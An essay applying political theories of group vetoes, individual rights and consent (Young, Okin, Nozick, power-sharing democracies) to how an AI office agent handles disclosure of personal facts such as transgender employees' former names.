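The philosopher Iris Marion Young (1990), in *The Politics of Difference*, defends an actual veto. She starts from the claim that formally equal procedures favour people who already have power. She cites Jane Mansbridge's study of a New England town meeting, in which women, Black people and working-class people took part less than white middle-class men, who were more practised at speaking persuasively. Young also thinks that nobody can fully set aside their own social position, so asking everyone to be impartial won't correct the imbalance. She concludes that a democracy should support oppressed groups in three ways:

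- public resources to help their members organise
- a duty on decision-makers to show that they have considered the group's proposals
- a veto over policies that affect the group directly, such as reproductive policy for women or land use on Native American reservations.

Most of Young's reasons support the first two measures. She argues that group representation makes the public agenda fairer, brings out needs that privileged people overlook and adds to what the public knows. It also forces people to defend their demands as just to others with different experiences. The case for a veto also needs the premise that a fair hearing won't be enough. Young supports this premise by arguing that privileged people seldom protect the interests of the oppressed, partly because their privilege depends to some degree on the oppression continuing.

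That premise is more convincing for land than for the staff directory. A company might profit from taking a reservation's water, but colleagues gain almost nothing from seeing a former name in the directory, and most of them have never thought about it. If a hearing raised their support for the ban from 20% to about 46%, an ordinary vote would pass it. A veto matters more when outsiders understand the harm and still prefer the benefit.

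Young makes the veto more workable by limiting which groups can hold it. They must be oppressed or disadvantaged, which is her answer to the fear that groups with special representation would multiply without end. They must also share practices or a way of life. She excludes ideological groups, such as socialists and opponents of abortion, and people who merely suffer the same effect, such as everyone downwind of the same smokestacks.

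The last exclusion is a serious gap for an AI agent. Suppose the directory agent is about to publish the office locations of several employees who are hiding from violent former partners. Publication could endanger their lives, but they may share no culture and may never have met, so they don't form a social group in Young's sense. The all-affected principle easily covers them, and a general rule about disclosing people's whereabouts would protect them whether or not they are a group.

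### Two groups with incompatible demands

Suppose some religious employees want the office agent never to distribute blasphemous material. Other employees, including people who have left the same religion, want it never to suppress criticism of religion. Both groups are minorities and can describe a history of mistreatment. An employee asks the agent to circulate an essay arguing that a sacred text is a forgery.

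A veto over actions doesn't treat the believers and the critics equally. The believers can veto circulating the essay, but the critics want it circulated, so they have nothing to veto. A filter that blocks whatever any group forbids therefore favours silence in every conflict of this kind, unless it counts refusal as an action. In that case both options are forbidden, and the agent has no permitted choice.

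One response is to examine the kind of harm each group alleges. Lagerspetz discusses "nosy" preferences, which concern how other people live, and gives the example of a religious fundamentalist who feels harmed by the thought that his neighbours may have same-sex relationships. He thinks the all-affected principle has to exclude such harms, but finds it difficult to do so without letting somebody else decide what is good for people. The transgender employee's objection clearly isn't nosy, since it concerns a fact about herself, but an objection to colleagues reading a critical essay looks much more like a nosy preference.

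Believers could reply that mockery of their religion also encourages people to mistreat them. This is a claim about harm to themselves, and in some places it would be true. It supports a narrower ban on material that threatens or harasses believers, which would still allow most criticism of doctrine. The critics could accept that ban, and it seems fair to both groups, though it relies on a view of harm that some believers reject. A developer who counts objections still has to take a side on what harm includes.

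### Dissenters and the boundaries of the group

Treating a group as a single voice can also silence some of its members, as the disagreement measured among annotators of reclaimed slurs suggests. Political theorists call the people at risk "minorities within minorities". Okin (1998), in *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, argues that defenders of group rights overlook power differences between men and women within a culture, especially at home. She notes that religious and cultural minorities often most want control over laws on marriage, divorce and child custody, which affect women more than men. Spinner-Halev observes that a group right often gives power to the group's leaders, who are frequently men with traditional views.

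An AI system could easily reproduce this problem. Suppose that most members of a religious community want a chatbot never to explain civil divorce to anyone in the community. A woman there who is trying to leave a violent marriage is also part of the affected group, and she needs the information that the majority wants withheld.

In *Culture Constrains*, Halley discusses Will Kymlicka's argument that a group can protect itself from outsiders without threatening its own members' autonomy. The ban on former names restricts what others may do to transgender people, while the ban on divorce advice restricts what a member may do for herself. Halley believes that the problems with cultural rights go deeper than this distinction. But the system can still use it to refuse the worst kind of veto, one that stops members from getting help they have asked for.

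Group approval can also harm dissenters. If most transgender staff approved the pronoun listing on everyone's behalf, the listing would expose those who have not come out at work. So a group that can forbid outsiders from doing something to its members shouldn't also be able to permit it on behalf of members who object.

Okin wants dissenters included when groups negotiate. In *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, Bhabha criticises her suggestion that younger women who have not been "co-opted" should represent women's interests, saying it smacks of "divide and rule". If outsiders choose which members count as independent, they can choose the ones who agree with them. Young would instead have each group represent the oppressed groups within it, so that a Black caucus gives its women a specific voice and a women's caucus does the same for its Black members. This leaves the choice to members, but an office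 with ten transgender employees can't divide them much further without identifying individuals.

Every group veto also depends on an earlier decision, made by someone other than the group, about who belongs to it. Lagerspetz notes that a democracy can't settle who should vote by holding a vote, because it would first have to settle who votes on that. A developer has the same problem. If anyone can claim membership, opponents of a ban can join the group and vote it down. But if members must prove that they belong, transgender employees have to disclose the fact the ban should keep private.

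### A right that needs no vote

A right avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on how many people claim it. Robert Nozick opened his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* by claiming that individuals have rights, and that there are things no person or group may do to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that he understood these rights as side constraints, which limit how anyone may pursue a goal, even a good one. Reducing the total number of violations doesn't justify committing one. Nozick would forbid killing one innocent person even if this were the only way to stop someone else from killing three. An agent that treated privacy as a side constraint would refuse to publish one employee's former name, even to prevent another system from publishing three employees' names.

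Nozick's argument rests on the separateness of persons. Someone may accept a painful operation for her own health because she gets the benefit. But when one person suffers for the good of society, other people get the benefit, and their gain doesn't make up for her loss. By this reasoning, a thousand colleagues' small conveniences can't be added together to justify exposing one of them.

Nozick's argument has gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a utilitarian needn't believe in any larger being, and can hold that it's rational to reduce total harm, whoever suffers it. It also finds that Nozick doesn't adequately explain why rights should override everything except, perhaps, the need to avoid a "catastrophic moral horror". *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) similarly accuses him of sliding from "to some extent"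 to "entirely". Nozick's list of rights covers life, liberty, property and contract, so a right against disclosure would need a separate defence.

People who reject his politics can still accept rights of this form. Goodin would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything, but he also holds that some matters belong to a private sphere where majorities may not interfere. He mentions privacy and dignity among the usual reasons for protecting it.

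The person who holds a right can usually waive it. A boxer who agrees to a match waives the right not to be punched by the other boxer during it. Similarly, an employee who asks the agent to list both her names waives her protection, and other transgender staff have no reason to stop her. If the group held a veto, she might need its permission to publish a fact about herself.

In one chapter, Nozick also allowed people to cross another person's boundary without consent in some cases if they paid compensation afterwards. He did not allow it where full compensation would be impossible or very difficult. Disclosing someone's transition to colleagues is a clear example, since no payment can make the colleagues forget it. Even this weaker version of a right would require the agent to ask first.

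The employee should therefore decide what happens to her own entry, and a privacy rule should stop the agent from publishing a name until she does. Transgender staff as a group should help decide what else the rule covers, such as old email threads.

### Three ways to build this into an agent

These arguments suggest three designs. In the first, the developer fixes a short list of rights in advance, and groups specify what each right covers. For example, the list might forbid revealing sensitive personal facts without consent. Transgender staff would add former names and old email signatures, while people hiding from violent partners would add office locations. In the second, a group can veto an action, subject to review. In the third, the agent asks each person whom the action would expose. The table assumes the developer implements each design competently.

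| What the agent is about to do | Rights fixed in advance | Group veto with review | Individual consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a former name without asking | Forbids | Forbids if the reviewer upholds the veto | Forbids |
| List both names at the employee's request | Permits, because she has waived the right | Forbids, unless the veto exempts volunteers | Permits |
| List everyone's pronouns | Lists only those who agree, if the right covers pronouns | Permits, because most of the group accept it | Lists only those who agree |
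| Report that one person in a team of six is transgender | Depends on whether the right covers unnamed people | Forbids if the reviewer upholds the veto | Unclear whom to ask |

The best objection to a fixed list is that its writers can't foresee every serious interest, and minorities may have had little part in writing it. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025) argues similarly that when a constitution lists the matters each community may veto, negotiators have an incentive to demand the longest possible list, which later generations find difficult to change. Software is much easier to amend than a constitution, so an AI developer can keep the rights general and update how they apply whenever a group finds a gap. But the developer can weaken those protections just as easily, so removing a right should require outside approval.

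Review is meant to prevent groups from overusing vetoes, as has happened in Northern Ireland's Assembly. There, 30 members can sign a petition that may force a vote requiring support from both main communities. Members submitted 159 petitions between 1998 and 2017. Some concerned matters such as the Irish language and flags, but 19 were about welfare reform and five about same-sex marriage. Under a 2020 agreement, petitioners must state their grounds, and a 14-day consideration period follows. Nobody submitted a petition in the next two years, but in February 2022 one party brought down the executive instead.

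*Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* argues that a community should have to justify its veto with reasons that people outside it could also accept. The community may judge how important an interest is to its own members, but that importance alone doesn't justify a veto. The ban on former names would easily meet this standard, because anyone can understand wanting to control a personal fact that could put them in danger. A ban on blasphemy would fail if the only reason for it were that one religion is true.

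One objection to reviewing vetoes is that the reviewer takes back the power the veto was supposed to give. In the article's example, a community that has faced housing discrimination tries to veto giving local councils control of housing. Human rights law doesn't settle which level of government should allocate homes, so the veto fails, even though the community's fears may later come true. The article replies that an unreviewed veto lets one community decide for everybody. It suggests having an independent human rights commission review vetoes, because Bosnian Serb parties have attacked the constitutional court that reviews some vetoes in Bosnia.

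How much harm a mistaken review does depends on whether anyone can undo the AI agent's action. Belgium's "alarm bell" suspends a disputed law for 30 days while the government looks for a solution. An agent could similarly hold back a disclosure until the review ends. The reviewer could also require stronger reasons to permit permanent harm than temporary harm.

Consent gives the affected person the most control, but an employee may feel unable to refuse her employer. Her refusal may also be revealing, because if everyone else in her department agrees to publish their previous names, colleagues may wonder why hers is blank. The developer can reduce this pressure by asking everyone the same question, treating silence as a refusal and leaving the field out of the directory unless someone chooses to add it. These precautions answer much of the objection when an action exposes one identifiable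 person.

A report that counts the transgender staff on a team of six names nobody, but colleagues will start guessing, and they may harass someone who isn't transgender. One member's consent can't remove that risk for the other five, and asking each of them whether the report is about them would make things worse. A group veto is useful here because individual consent isn't enough. Transgender staff could object to any count for a small team, and a reviewer could uphold that objection while still allowing a total for a company of several thousand people.
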